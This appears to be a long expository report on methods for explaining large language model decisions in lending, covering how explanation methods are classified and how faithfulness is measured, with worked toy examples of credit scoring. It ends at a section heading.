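# Explaining Large Language Model Decisions: Methods, Faithfulness and the Duty to Give Reasons in Lending

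## Language models, credit decisions and what an explanation is

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant usually wants to know why, and in many countries the law requires the lender to explain. Until recently the reasons came from a person or from a scoring model, a conventional statistical or machine-learning model that turns an applicant's data into a risk score. Lenders have begun to use large language models in the lending process. A large language model is a program that continues text, so it can turn a loan file into a summary, a recommendation or a letter. It can also produce a fluent account of its own reasons when asked, but nothing in the way it works guarantees that the account is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents what the model did.

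### The same file as a row and as a prompt

Take an invented applicant who asks for a $6,000 personal loan and gets a refusal. The applicant has had credit for only 14 months and is using 87% of the limit on existing cards. The file also shows one delinquency (here, a payment more than 30 days late) and five recent credit inquiries, the traces that stay on a credit report when lenders check it after an application. A scoring model receives all this as one row of a table:

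| Age of oldest account (months) | Available credit in use (%) | Late payments, past year | Inquiries, past six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 87 | 1 | 5 |

Whoever built the model fixed the columns before this applicant turned up, and past loans with known outcomes supplied the weights. Logistic regression, one of the oldest designs, multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total into a probability of default. With made-up weights:

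z = −3.5 − 0.015 × (months) + 0.02 × (% in use) + 0.8 × (late payments) + 0.15 × (inquiries)

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The applicant's total is −0.42, which gives a probability of about 40% that they will fail to repay. A lender with a cut-off at 10% refuses the loan. The 40% is a prediction about events outside the model, so the lender can check it later by counting how many applicants fail to repay. If the model is well calibrated, that will be roughly 40 of every 100 applicants with that score.

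A language model has no columns. Its input is a prompt, which is simply whatever text someone gives it:

> You are reviewing an application for a $6,000 personal loan. The applicant's oldest account is 14 months old. The applicant is using 87% of the credit available on existing cards. One payment in the past year was more than 30 days late. Five lenders have checked the applicant's credit report in the past six months. The applicant writes: "My hours were cut last winter and I missed a payment. I have been back at full time since March." Should the lender approve or deny this application? Answer with one word.

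Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, in which the numbers at each position mix with those from the positions before it. At the end of the prompt the model computes a score, s, for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

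probability of token i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all tokens j)

The program then picks a token, often by a random draw that favours the probable ones, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. A one-page letter takes several hundred rounds. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the answer depends partly on any reasoning text the model writes before it (its chain of thought).

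For the prompt above, a model might give "deny" a probability of 0.83 and "approve" 0.14, with the remaining 0.03 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. The 0.83 is the probability that "deny" comes next, not the probability that the borrower will default. *Large Language Models for Credit Risk*, a textbook chapter on consumer lending, also distinguishes a language model, which is a distribution over sequences of tokens, from credit scoring, which estimates a future default. A lender can turn token probabilities into risk estimates only by calibrating them against the outcomes of past loans, as with any other score.

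The two formats also differ in which factors an explanation can include. An explanation of the scoring model can draw only on its four columns. The language model's prompt has more than a hundred tokens, and any of them can shift the probabilities, including those in the instruction and in the sentence about lost working hours, for which the table has no column. The order of the facts can shift them too. Rewriting "five lenders have checked the applicant's credit report" as "there are five inquiries on file" changes the language model's input but not the table row.

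### Where a language model can sit in a lending decision

The one-word prompt is the simplest use of a deciding model, a language model whose own output settles or recommends the credit decision. *Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 studies published between 2020 and 2025, some of which use GPT models to score credit directly, with reported success where training data is scarce.

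An explaining model puts another model's decision into words. In the usual design, the scoring model refuses the applicant, a separate procedure ranks the inputs by how much they affected the decision, and the language model turns the ranked list into a letter for an ordinary reader. The textbook chapter describes a language model in this position as "a rendering engine, not a decision engine". The letter only has to explain what happened before the language model started. However, it may not match the list, for example if the language model adds a reason the scoring model never used or softens one that it did.

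Language models can also process documents before an applicant is scored. A loan file holds payslips, bank statements and free-text notes that a scoring model cannot use directly. A language model can extract a figure from them, such as monthly income, and enter it in a column. It can also convert a whole passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers (384 or 768 in the chapter's examples) that represents the passage's content. The lender adds those numbers to the applicant's row and feeds the whole row to a scoring model. Golec and AlabdulJalil also found this combination of text model and tree-based scorer in the research literature. The combination makes decisions much harder to explain, because an applicant can dispute a wrong income figure, but "dimension 212 of the embedding was high" means nothing to anyone. According to the textbook chapter, the value of any gain in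 accuracy therefore depends on whether the lender can explain what the embedding contributed.

Finally, a language model can draft the loan memo, in which a bank's staff set out the case for or against a loan before a person decides. This is nominally clerical help, but in practice it is close to having the model decide, because the memo may end with a recommendation, and a loan officer with forty files to review in an afternoon may not read much beyond the memo.

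### What lenders use

Adoption figures for generative AI, which includes language models, are high but cover all uses together. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2026) surveyed 352 financial firms worldwide and found that 71% were adopting generative AI. It also found that 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, but that figure covers AI of any kind, including older statistical learning methods. The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, reported in its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026) that 85% of them were using generative AI in November 2026. The overview lists credit assessment among the banks' uses of AI but does not attribute it to generative AI in particular.

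The closest look at credit scoring itself comes from the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), a summary of meetings with 13 banks between May and August of that year. Ten of the banks used AI for credit scoring. None used generative AI for it, citing development time, cost and trustworthiness as obstacles. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) reported in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks relied mostly on models built from decision trees, and warned against generalising from so small a sample. The findings are also self-reported, and they may be out of date because the technology changes quickly and more than a year has passed.

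Staff at these banks generally saw the score and made the decision themselves, but the banks often automated decisions on small retail loans, the kind sought by the applicant in the example. The phrase "human in the loop" covered varying degrees of involvement, and in some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked.

In a February 2026 speech, *Technology is neutral, governance is not*, Pedro Machado of the ECB's Supervisory Board named three main areas for generative AI: IT operations, legal and document analysis, and front-line work such as customer support. Machado (2026) treated credit risk assessment separately, as a traditional use of AI. Evidence from lending departments is consistent with this. In a survey of credit portfolio managers by IACPM and McKinsey (2025), the priorities included underwriting support, meaning synthesizing material and drafting memos.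 EY's *How AI modernizes commercial loan document review* (2026) describes a global bank that uses AI to check commercial loan documents. US Bank, CoBank and Rocket presented their generative AI projects at an industry event in May 2026, and Crosman (2026), in *US Bank, CoBank, Rocket share AI use cases at AWS event*, judged the examples "more practical than transformational".

Some evidence suggests that lenders are moving towards using language models in the credit decision itself. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (October 2026) reported that banks were letting AI score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules. The AI used for scoring, at least, may not be a language model. Zest AI, which sells lending software, polled 106 US lenders in August 2025 and found that 67% had carried out a generative AI strategy or would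 do so by 2026. Zest AI has a commercial interest in reporting high adoption, and lenders with a strategy may not have deployed the technology.

On this evidence, lenders use language models mainly to read documents and draft memos. It is less clear how many use them to write refusal letters. The textbook chapter treats this as one of three standard uses, but it describes good design and doesn't count lenders. The evidence for models that decide consumer credit applications comes mostly from research papers. It may understate actual use, since any survey would list a bank as having a human in charge even if its staff approve whatever the draft memo recommends.

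### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as the answer a particular applicant got. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across all possible inputs. The toy scoring model provides both without extra work. Its weights are the global explanation, since they show that a late payment adds 0.8 to any applicant's total. The terms in this applicant's total are the local explanation: 1.74 for credit in use, 0.8 for the late payment, 0.75 for the inquiries and −0.21 for length of history.

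Models like this are readable by construction, because the arithmetic that produces the score also explains it. The explanation still depends on whom the applicant is compared with. In the terms just listed, credit in use hurt the applicant most and length of history helped slightly, but the comparison is with an applicant who has no history at all, which is an odd baseline. A typical successful borrower has 120 months of history, 30% of credit in use, no late payments and one inquiry. Compared with that borrower, the gaps are 1.59 for length of history, 1.14 for credit in use, 0.8 for the late payment and 0.6 for the inquiries. With the same weights, the short history is now the main reason for the refusal instead of a small advantage.

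Most newer scoring models are not readable in this way. The tree-based models that European banks favour typically add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. A person can follow any one tree but not the sum, so the lender needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the model's output. Several banks in the ECB workshops produced such explanations with tools that break a score down into the contribution of each input variable.

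A language model needs post-hoc explanation even more. It has billions of weights, and none of them is the weight on credit utilisation. People can read its plain English output, but not the computation that produced it. Global explanation is especially difficult. Someone studying the scoring model can vary four columns over their plausible ranges and see everything it does. The possible prompts for a language model are endless, so whoever tests it has to use a sample of files and hope that the next one resembles them.

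### Who asks, and what they ask

People with quite different jobs ask for "an explanation" of the same refusal:

| Who asks | The question | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did you refuse me, and what could I change? | A local explanation, short and in plain words |
| Loan officer | Should I follow this recommendation, or did the model miss something in the file? | A local explanation, before the decision |
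| Model validator, who tests a bank's models independently of the people who built them | Does the model respond sensibly to each factor, and where does it fail? | A global explanation, with test results |
| Supervisor | Does the bank understand the model well enough to control it, and who is accountable? | Global evidence, plus records of who checked what |
| Court | Did the stated reasons produce this decision, or did something unlawful? | A local explanation that survives cross-examination |

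Within a bank, Machado wants decision-makers to understand what drives a model's outputs, risk managers to be able to challenge them, internal auditors to review them independently and senior management to take responsibility for their use. He argues that a bank does not truly control a model if it cannot explain the model's behaviour in terms that are meaningful for decisions.

The ECB found no common understanding of explainability among the 13 participating banks. Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, while some could name the risk drivers behind an output but not how the system got from those drivers to the output. A list of drivers may be all an applicant needs, but a validator could do little with it, because the same drivers might combine sensibly for one applicant and absurdly for the next.

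The applicant is also the least able of the five to notice a wrong answer. The loan officer has the file, the validator and the supervisor can access the model, and a court can order the bank to hand over documents. The applicant has only a letter, and an explanation that cites the five inquiries will sound just as reasonable whether or not they had anything to do with the refusal.

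## How surveys classify explanation methods for language models

Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for explaining language models, and surveys classify them in several incompatible ways. The classification matters to a lender because methods listed together in a survey can support different statements to an applicant. In the toy scoring model, the late payment added 0.8 to the applicant's total, so the lender can truthfully say "your late payment counted against you." But it would be false to say "we would have approved you without it," because removing the late payment only lowers the predicted risk of default to about 23%, still above the 10% cut-off.

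### Sorting by training, scope and architecture

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) divides the field first by how developers get a model to do a task. In the older approach, they fine-tune a model of up to about a billion weights, such as Google's BERT, by training it further on labelled examples of the task. In the newer approach, they write a prompt for a much larger model.

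For fine-tuned models, the survey then separates local from global explanations. The local group contains word-importance scores, attention maps, examples and explanations written in plain language. The global group contains methods for finding out what knowledge the parts of a model hold. The half on prompted models is instead organized around research questions, such as why chain of thought helps and where false statements come from.

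Zhao and colleagues split the field this way because they think older methods work poorly on very large models. Many need too much computation at hundreds of billions of weights, and a simple stand-in model cannot capture what such a large model does. A bank would therefore have more methods to choose from if it fine-tuned a small model on its own loan files than if it prompted a commercial assistant. The division is not strict, though. Influence functions, which trace an output back to training examples, appear in the fine-tuning half, but the survey's largest example of their use is an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion weights. Much of the prompting half also consists of findings about models in general, which would not explain a particular loan refusal.

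*From Understanding to Utilization* (Luo and Specia, 2024) covers only base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. It divides methods mainly into local and global analysis. Local analysis covers word-importance scores and the study of individual layers. Global analysis covers probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal numbers to see what information they hold, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the model's computation. The survey organizes work on the inside of the model better than the earlier survey does, but it has no category for a model's own account of its reasons, which is the explanation a loan officer would get by asking the model why.

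Two surveys from 2025 sort methods by architecture, the way a model's parts are arranged. Palikhe, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, set out the scheme in June, and Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in a longer *Towards Transparent AI*, set it out again in September. The papers have three authors in common, nearly the same title and mostly the same examples, so they are probably two versions of one project and shouldn't count as independent support for the scheme. It has three groups:

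- Encoder-only models, such as BERT, read a whole text in both directions at once.
- Decoder-only models, such as GPT-4, work from left to right and generate text.
- Encoder-decoder models, such as Google's T5, read with one part and write with another.

Architecture affects whether a method transfers from one model to another. A word-importance score designed for a model that labels a finished text needs reworking for one that produces its answer token by token. But the scheme gives little indication of what kind of explanation a method produces, since word-importance methods appear under all three headings. It also can't separate the model that makes a decision from the model that explains it, because a lender could use the same GPT-style model for both.

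### Sorting by technique, or by several dimensions at once

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) acknowledges that the field has no single taxonomy and groups methods by technique. Some methods examine the model's attention weights. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. Still others mask parts of the input and observe how the output changes, or look for influential training examples.

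Kancharla also ran three methods on one model, a small relative of BERT fine-tuned to label short sentences as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients, a gradient method, gave fairly stable scores and picked out words such as "wonderful". SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, gave scores that varied noticeably between runs. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, was the fastest but often pointed to punctuation or to a marker the software adds at the start of every text.

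This is weak evidence about models as large as those used to make decisions. Kancharla judged the results by inspection and counted a method as faithful if the words it highlighted "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. If the small model did rely on punctuation, attention rollout would have scored badly even though it was right.

Schneider (2024), in *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)*, objects that the usual categories are "not conceptually clean". Word-importance methods are named for what the explanation looks like, whereas mechanistic interpretability is named for what researchers examine and how. Schneider instead describes each method along several dimensions, including the access it needs, whether the model explains itself or something else explains it, and how much of the output the explanation covers.

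The last of these is helpful for lending. Even for a single input, a generated text raises the question of which part needs explaining. A one-word answer has only one candidate, but an officer reading a loan memo might ask why it recommends refusal, why it mentions the applicant's reduced hours, or why it sounds so sure. Schneider found little work on questions like these, and no technique designed to explain a whole exchange between a person and a model. Schneider still used the familiar categories in the survey because readers know them.

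### Three hard cases

Chain of thought fits badly into most of these schemes. Palikhe and colleagues label it "prompt-time" rather than post-hoc. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classifies it as intrinsic interpretability, meaning the model is understandable by design. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025) reserves the word "inherently" for models such as linear regression and decision trees, which people can read without any special additions.

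The stricter usage is safer. In the toy regression, anyone can check how much the late payment contributed. A sentence in a chain of thought, such as "the late payment suggests strained finances", also affects what follows, but nobody can tell from the sentence how much the answer depended on it, or whether the model would have written "deny" anyway. The text serves as working notes while the model produces its answer, and becomes a self-explanation only when someone uses it as one, as when the lender files it as the reason for the refusal.

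Attention maps raise a different difficulty, because they describe the model's internals but people tend to read them as showing how much each part of the input mattered. When a layer mixes the numbers at different positions in the text, the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. A map might show that, in one layer, the last position in the prompt took 40% of its mix from the position of the word "late". This doesn't mean that the late payment was 40% of the reason for the decision, because by then the position of "late" also carries information from the words before it, and later layers transform the result again. Zhao and colleagues describe a long dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation. Several studies found that it often misses the words that matter most, while others criticised how those studies tested it.

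The local-global division describes how someone uses a method better than it describes the method itself, as causal tracing shows. Researchers run a model on a prompt, disrupt the computation, and then restore one internal part at a time to see which part brings the right answer back. Luo and Specia class this as global, while Palikhe and colleagues class ROME, an editing method that relies on it, as local. Both choices are defensible, since each run concerns one prompt but researchers average many runs to learn where a model stores facts. *Towards Transparent AI* classed ACDC, a program that searches for the part of a network responsible for a behaviour, as local in its June version and global in its September version.

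### Sorting by what the explanation is about

A more useful question for a lender is what the explanation makes a claim about, because that determines what evidence could show it to be wrong. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) comes close to this with three groups: explanations from the input, from the knowledge inside the model and from the training samples. Adding the model's stated reasons and changed inputs makes five families:

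| The claim is about | Example method | Access it needs | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input | Shapley values | Running the model on many altered prompts; token probabilities give finer results | A number for each word or fact |
| The model's internals | Causal tracing | The weights and the intermediate numbers | A map of the parts that affected the answer |
| The training data | Influence functions | The weights and the training data | A ranked list of training texts |
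| The model's own stated reasons | Asking the model why it gave its answer | Its text output | Sentences |
| A changed input | A search for the smallest edit that turns "deny" into "approve" | Running the model again on edited prompts | An edited file or a list of changes |

This classification makes the hard cases easier to place. A chain of thought that a lender offers as the reason belongs with stated reasons. An attention map belongs with internals if it is used only to show how the model combined its internal values. A claim, based on that map, that the late payment drove the refusal is a claim about the input. It needs evidence about the input, such as how the answer changes when the late payment is removed from the prompt.

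The same is true of a letter written by an explaining model. It reads like a self-explanation, but it makes a claim about the scoring model's inputs, so the lender can check it against the ranked list of factors. Bilal and colleagues survey this use of language models and put such narratives in a separate category, "human-centered", which describes their audience but not what they make claims about.

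According to Schneider, most techniques need white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and internal numbers and sometimes its training data. Self-explanation is the main exception, and masking words gives a coarser importance score without that access. Schneider also lists counterfactual explanations as white-box, but only because they share a category with training-data influence. Some programs use a model's gradients to find good edits to the input, but checking whether an edit changes the answer only requires running the model again.

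A lender that sends prompts to a commercial model and gets text back can therefore use three of the five families: input, stated reasons and changed input. If it runs a model whose weights are public, it can study the internals too. Developers seldom release the training data, but a lender that fine-tuned such a model on its own past decisions would have that part of the data and could examine which past cases made the model more likely to refuse a particular application.

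### Open problems, and which ones affect applicants

Some items on the surveys' research agendas have little to do with explaining a refused loan. Zhao and colleagues ask where the abilities of large models come from and why so many of their attention components are redundant. Schneider calls for explanations of generated video and 3D objects.

Nearly every survey discusses how much computation a method needs, and this matters somewhat more. Exact Shapley values require a result for every combination of factors, which means 16 combinations for a table row with four columns and about 10^30 for a prompt of 100 tokens. A lender can avoid much of this computation by scoring whole facts instead of tokens. The invented applicant's prompt contains about six facts, and their roughly 64 combinations are few enough to compute exactly. A forty-page business loan file would still need approximations,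 which can vary from run to run.

Instability is a worse problem for individuals. Bilal and colleagues warn that a small change in the input can alter a post-hoc explanation even when the prediction stays the same. Two applicants with almost identical files could then get different reasons for the same refusal. A validator who checks averages over thousands of files might never notice this.

Zhao and colleagues also report that models take shortcuts. In one study they cite, models used information better when it was at the beginning or end of a long text than when it was in the middle. If that holds for loan files, the position of a payslip could affect the outcome, and none of the usual reasons for refusing credit would describe that effect.

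Schneider also notes that fluent self-explanations are easy to understand but not necessarily faithful. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, a 2026 paper, adds that a fluent narrative may hide the signs that a reader, such as a loan applicant, would use to judge how reliable an answer is.

The most basic problem is that nobody has a set of known correct explanations for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues point out that this lack of ground truth makes it hard to design explanation methods and to tell whether they work. Researchers have not agreed on definitions either. *Position* (2026) used a language model to sort papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by whether each paper claimed to be about explainability, because there was no formal definition to apply. Surveys even differ on what a standard test measures. Researchers delete the words that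 an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's output changes. Luo and Specia present this as a test of plausibility, and Zhao and colleagues as a test of faithfulness.

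## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Surveys can disagree about what the deletion test measures partly because many researchers have used "faithful" and "plausible" loosely. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) defined an explanation as faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", and plausible if it convinces people. They also acknowledged that the field had no standard definition of a model's reasoning process and no standard way to compare two such processes. In practice, researchers mostly test the model's behaviour, as in the deletion test.

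Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so someone who looks hard enough will find an input where it misleads. They argue that researchers should ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs, instead of collecting counterexamples.

### Properties that are easy to confuse with faithfulness

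Suppose a deciding model refused the applicant from the earlier example because of the five recent inquiries. The lender has tested this and found that the model approves the applicant with four inquiries, while changing any other fact in the file still leads to a refusal. Yet the lender's letter gives the late payment as the reason.

The letter is plausible because the applicant remembers missing the payment. The real reason might be less convincing, especially to someone who asked five lenders for quotes in one week to find the cheapest loan. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot test faithfulness by judging explanations, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the difference between faithfulness and plausibility as the difference between what the model does and what a human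 would do with the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the models' answers were wrong.

Experiments also show that the explanation closest to human judgement is not always the most faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and compared several ways of scoring words. Attention weights came closest to the human markings on five of the seven. But deleting the words with the most attention did not produce the largest drop in the model's confidence on any of them.

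Faithfulness also does not depend on whether the decision was correct. If four of the five inquiries belong to someone else with the same name, and the applicant would have repaid the loan, the refusal was a mistake. A letter citing the inquiries would still be faithful, and it would help the applicant find the mistake. If the applicant would have defaulted, the refusal was right, but the letter about the late payment is still unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore rule out tests of faithfulness that depend on knowing the correct answer.

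They also reject judging faithfulness by whether an explanation helps people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. A loan officer would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted commas and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting never showed what the model relied on.

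An explanation is stable if similar applicants get similar explanations. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures this by the largest change in the explanation when the input changes by no more than a set amount. An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score, so a lender could get one by telling every refused applicant "late payment". Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. For example, a model might refuse anyone using more than 85% of their credit and use inquiries to decide only the cases below that line. If it refused two applicants with nearly identical files, one at 84% and the other at 86%, a faithful explanation would cite inquiries for the first and credit use for the second.

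### Predicting the model from its explanation

Simulatability is how well a reader can predict the model's output with the help of the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the reader sees the input and the explanation and predicts the output. This is no use for testing refusal letters, because they state the output. In counterfactual simulation, the reader sees the original input, output and explanation, and predicts what the model would do with a changed input, such as the same applicant without the late payment.

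Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn counterfactual simulation into a measure of faithfulness:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Accuracy is the share of changed inputs on which the reader predicts the model correctly. If explanations raise it from 80% to 85%, they remove a quarter of the reader's errors, a gain of 25% (0.05 / 0.20). Mayne and colleagues used five language models as readers and tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most cases were table rows rewritten as text, on subjects such as heart disease and income. The models' explanations of their own answers produced gains of 11% to 37%. But depending on the model, roughly 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction.

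How much an explanation helps depends on the reader as well as the explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes. Their explanations were confident, specific and often wrong, and they helped weaker readers but hurt stronger ones.

A reader can also predict well from a false explanation. If nearly everyone in the lender's files who has a late payment also has at least five inquiries, someone who believed the letter about the late payment would predict most of the model's decisions correctly and be wrong only about the rare applicant with one but not the other. Mayne and colleagues take their changed inputs from real records, which keeps the test realistic but means it includes few such applicants. Conversely, a printout of several hundred decision trees is a completely faithful account of a tree-based scoring model,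 but few applicants could predict anything from it.

### Measuring faithfulness by changing the input

A letter in ordinary words is hard to score. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defines its faithfulness as the difference between the concepts it implies were influential and those that really were. The most common measures start from something more definite: either an attribution, or a rationale, which is a selection of the parts of the input that mattered. DeYoung and colleagues use two measures for rationales:

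sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

Here x is the full input, r is the rationale, and p is the probability the model gives to the answer it chose on the full input. The model sees the full input for p(x), only the rationale for p(r alone), and everything except the rationale for p(x without r). If the rationale was enough to produce the answer, sufficiency is close to zero. If the answer depended on the rationale, comprehensiveness is high. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident in its answer when the rationale was removed.

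DeYoung and colleagues score an attribution by taking the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn as the rationale and averaging the results. Papers differ on whether a higher score is better. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026), high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good.

A small example uses a different deciding model, whose only input is the four facts in the applicant's table row, written out as sentences. It gives "deny" a probability of 0.90. The model has learned two patterns, either of which is enough for a refusal: a short history with heavy use of credit, or a late payment with many inquiries. Letter A lists both facts from the first pattern, while Letter B lists one from each, the heavy use and the late payment.

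| | "Deny" with only the named facts | "Deny" without the named facts | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06 | 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14 |
| Letter B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |

Letter A scores better on sufficiency because its two facts are enough for a refusal by themselves. Letter B scores better on comprehensiveness because without its two facts neither pattern is complete and the model approves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) counts only whether the answer changes, not the size of the drop, but its method would also favor Letter A on sufficiency and Letter B on comprehensiveness.

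Yeh and colleagues proposed a measure called infidelity, which tests the sizes of the numbers in an attribution as well as their order:

infidelity = E[(φ · I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

- x is the list of input values, and s(x) is the model's score for it.
- I is a list of changes, one for each input, which the tester draws at random from a chosen distribution. The changed input is x − I.
- φ is the attribution, with one number for each input.
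- φ · I multiplies each change by the attribution for that input and adds up the results. This is the fall in score that the attribution predicts, while s(x) − s(x − I) is the fall that occurs.
- E is the average over many draws of I.

Lower is better, and zero means the attribution predicted every change exactly. The toy scoring model's weights achieve zero for the applicant's total. For example, removing the late payment changes that column by 1, so its weight predicts that the total will fall by 0.8, and it does, from −0.42 to −1.22.

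These measures are still in use: *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies all three to six language models.

### Opposite rankings

Letters A and B illustrate a general problem. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that any two of the three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They construct a model with four yes/no inputs and a score of 20, and compare three attributions for it. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, they use the two inputs with the highest numbers in each attribution as the rationale.

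| Attribution to the four inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

In the example, each attribution ranks first on one measure, which shows that reversals are possible but not how often they happen. DeYoung and colleagues found that, on all seven of their datasets, the method with the best comprehensiveness also had the best sufficiency. The two measures agreed less on lower-ranked methods. Gradients had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five, by at most 0.015. Reversals may therefore matter mainly when explanations are close in quality, although these results are averages over many texts and could hide larger disagreements about individual cases.

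Shanklin and colleagues explain the reversals by dividing a measure into three parts. The comparisons are the changed inputs the tester gives the model. The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good result in a single comparison, and the aggregation combines the results into one number. Sufficiency uses one comparison, with the rationale alone, and the result is good if the score stays high. Comprehensiveness also uses one comparison, with the rationale removed, and the result is good if the score falls. Infidelity uses many comparisons, assesses each by the squared gap between the predicted and actual change, and averages the results. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

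On this account, the measures test different claims. An applicant could correctly read letter A as "these facts were enough to refuse you", or wrongly read it as "without these facts we would have approved you". Shanklin and colleagues argue that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by what the explanation explains, what the rules require it to disclose, and what purpose the disclosure serves. They apply this test to US denial notices and find that it settles some of the choices but leaves others open.

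In the small case, an applicant checking a credit report for errors would find letter B more useful, because correcting both facts in letter A would leave the other pattern, and the refusal, in place. A validator who wants to know whether the model had adequate grounds to refuse might prefer letter A.

The choice of comparisons alone can determine which method ranks best. Yeh and colleagues show that one distribution of changes makes Shapley values the best possible attribution, and another does so for gradients. In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) found similar effects in graph neural networks, which process linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. They argue that a bank certifying its explanations as faithful must disclose the settings it used, because otherwise customers may trust explanations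 that are not faithful enough for their needs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Deleting part of an input can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. For example, loan files normally include a payment history. If a tester deletes the sentence containing that history to measure how much a late payment mattered, the model may become less confident in its answer because the file is unusual, and the test will then overstate or understate the late payment's importance.

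*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. When a deletion produces a strange input, however, the output depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers that training started from. The deletion certainly caused the change in output for that particular model, but the change may not reflect what the model learned. The paper gives the example of a model trained to label single words as positive or negative. A tester replaces the word with a marker for missing text and compares the outputs. The model never saw that marker in its training for the task, so its response is largely arbitrary, and every importance score depends on that response.

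Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of two small language models. The best method was either to replace the word with a marker or to block the model's attention to it, depending on the model and task. Replacing a word's internal numbers with zeros reduced accuracy by up to 10 points more than the marker did. They also trained models on texts with most of the words missing, so that such texts were no longer unusual. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average but changed the faithfulness scores a great deal. On yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best rationales found by random search had a comprehensiveness of 56 points in the ordinary models and 32 in the retrained ones. Some of that fall may be genuine, since a model trained on incomplete texts may depend less on any particular words. Still, the scores are hard to interpret when they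 depend so much on how the model handles missing words.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and only if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. A lender that sends prompts to a commercial model cannot retrain it to meet that last condition, but it can replace facts instead of deleting them, for example by writing "no payments were late". The edited file looks normal, but the test now compares the applicant with someone who always paid on time, and a different replacement could give a different answer.

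Deletion can also remove too little information. *Sentence-Level Attribution* found that comprehensiveness is a limited measure for generated text, because a model can produce plausible sentences from memory after the tester deletes their source. A model is unlikely to have memorized a loan applicant's file, but the facts in a file overlap. In the original example prompt, the applicant's statement mentions the missed payment, so the prompt would still include it after the tester deleted the sentence reporting it.

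### Bad measures, an incomplete requirement or the wrong target

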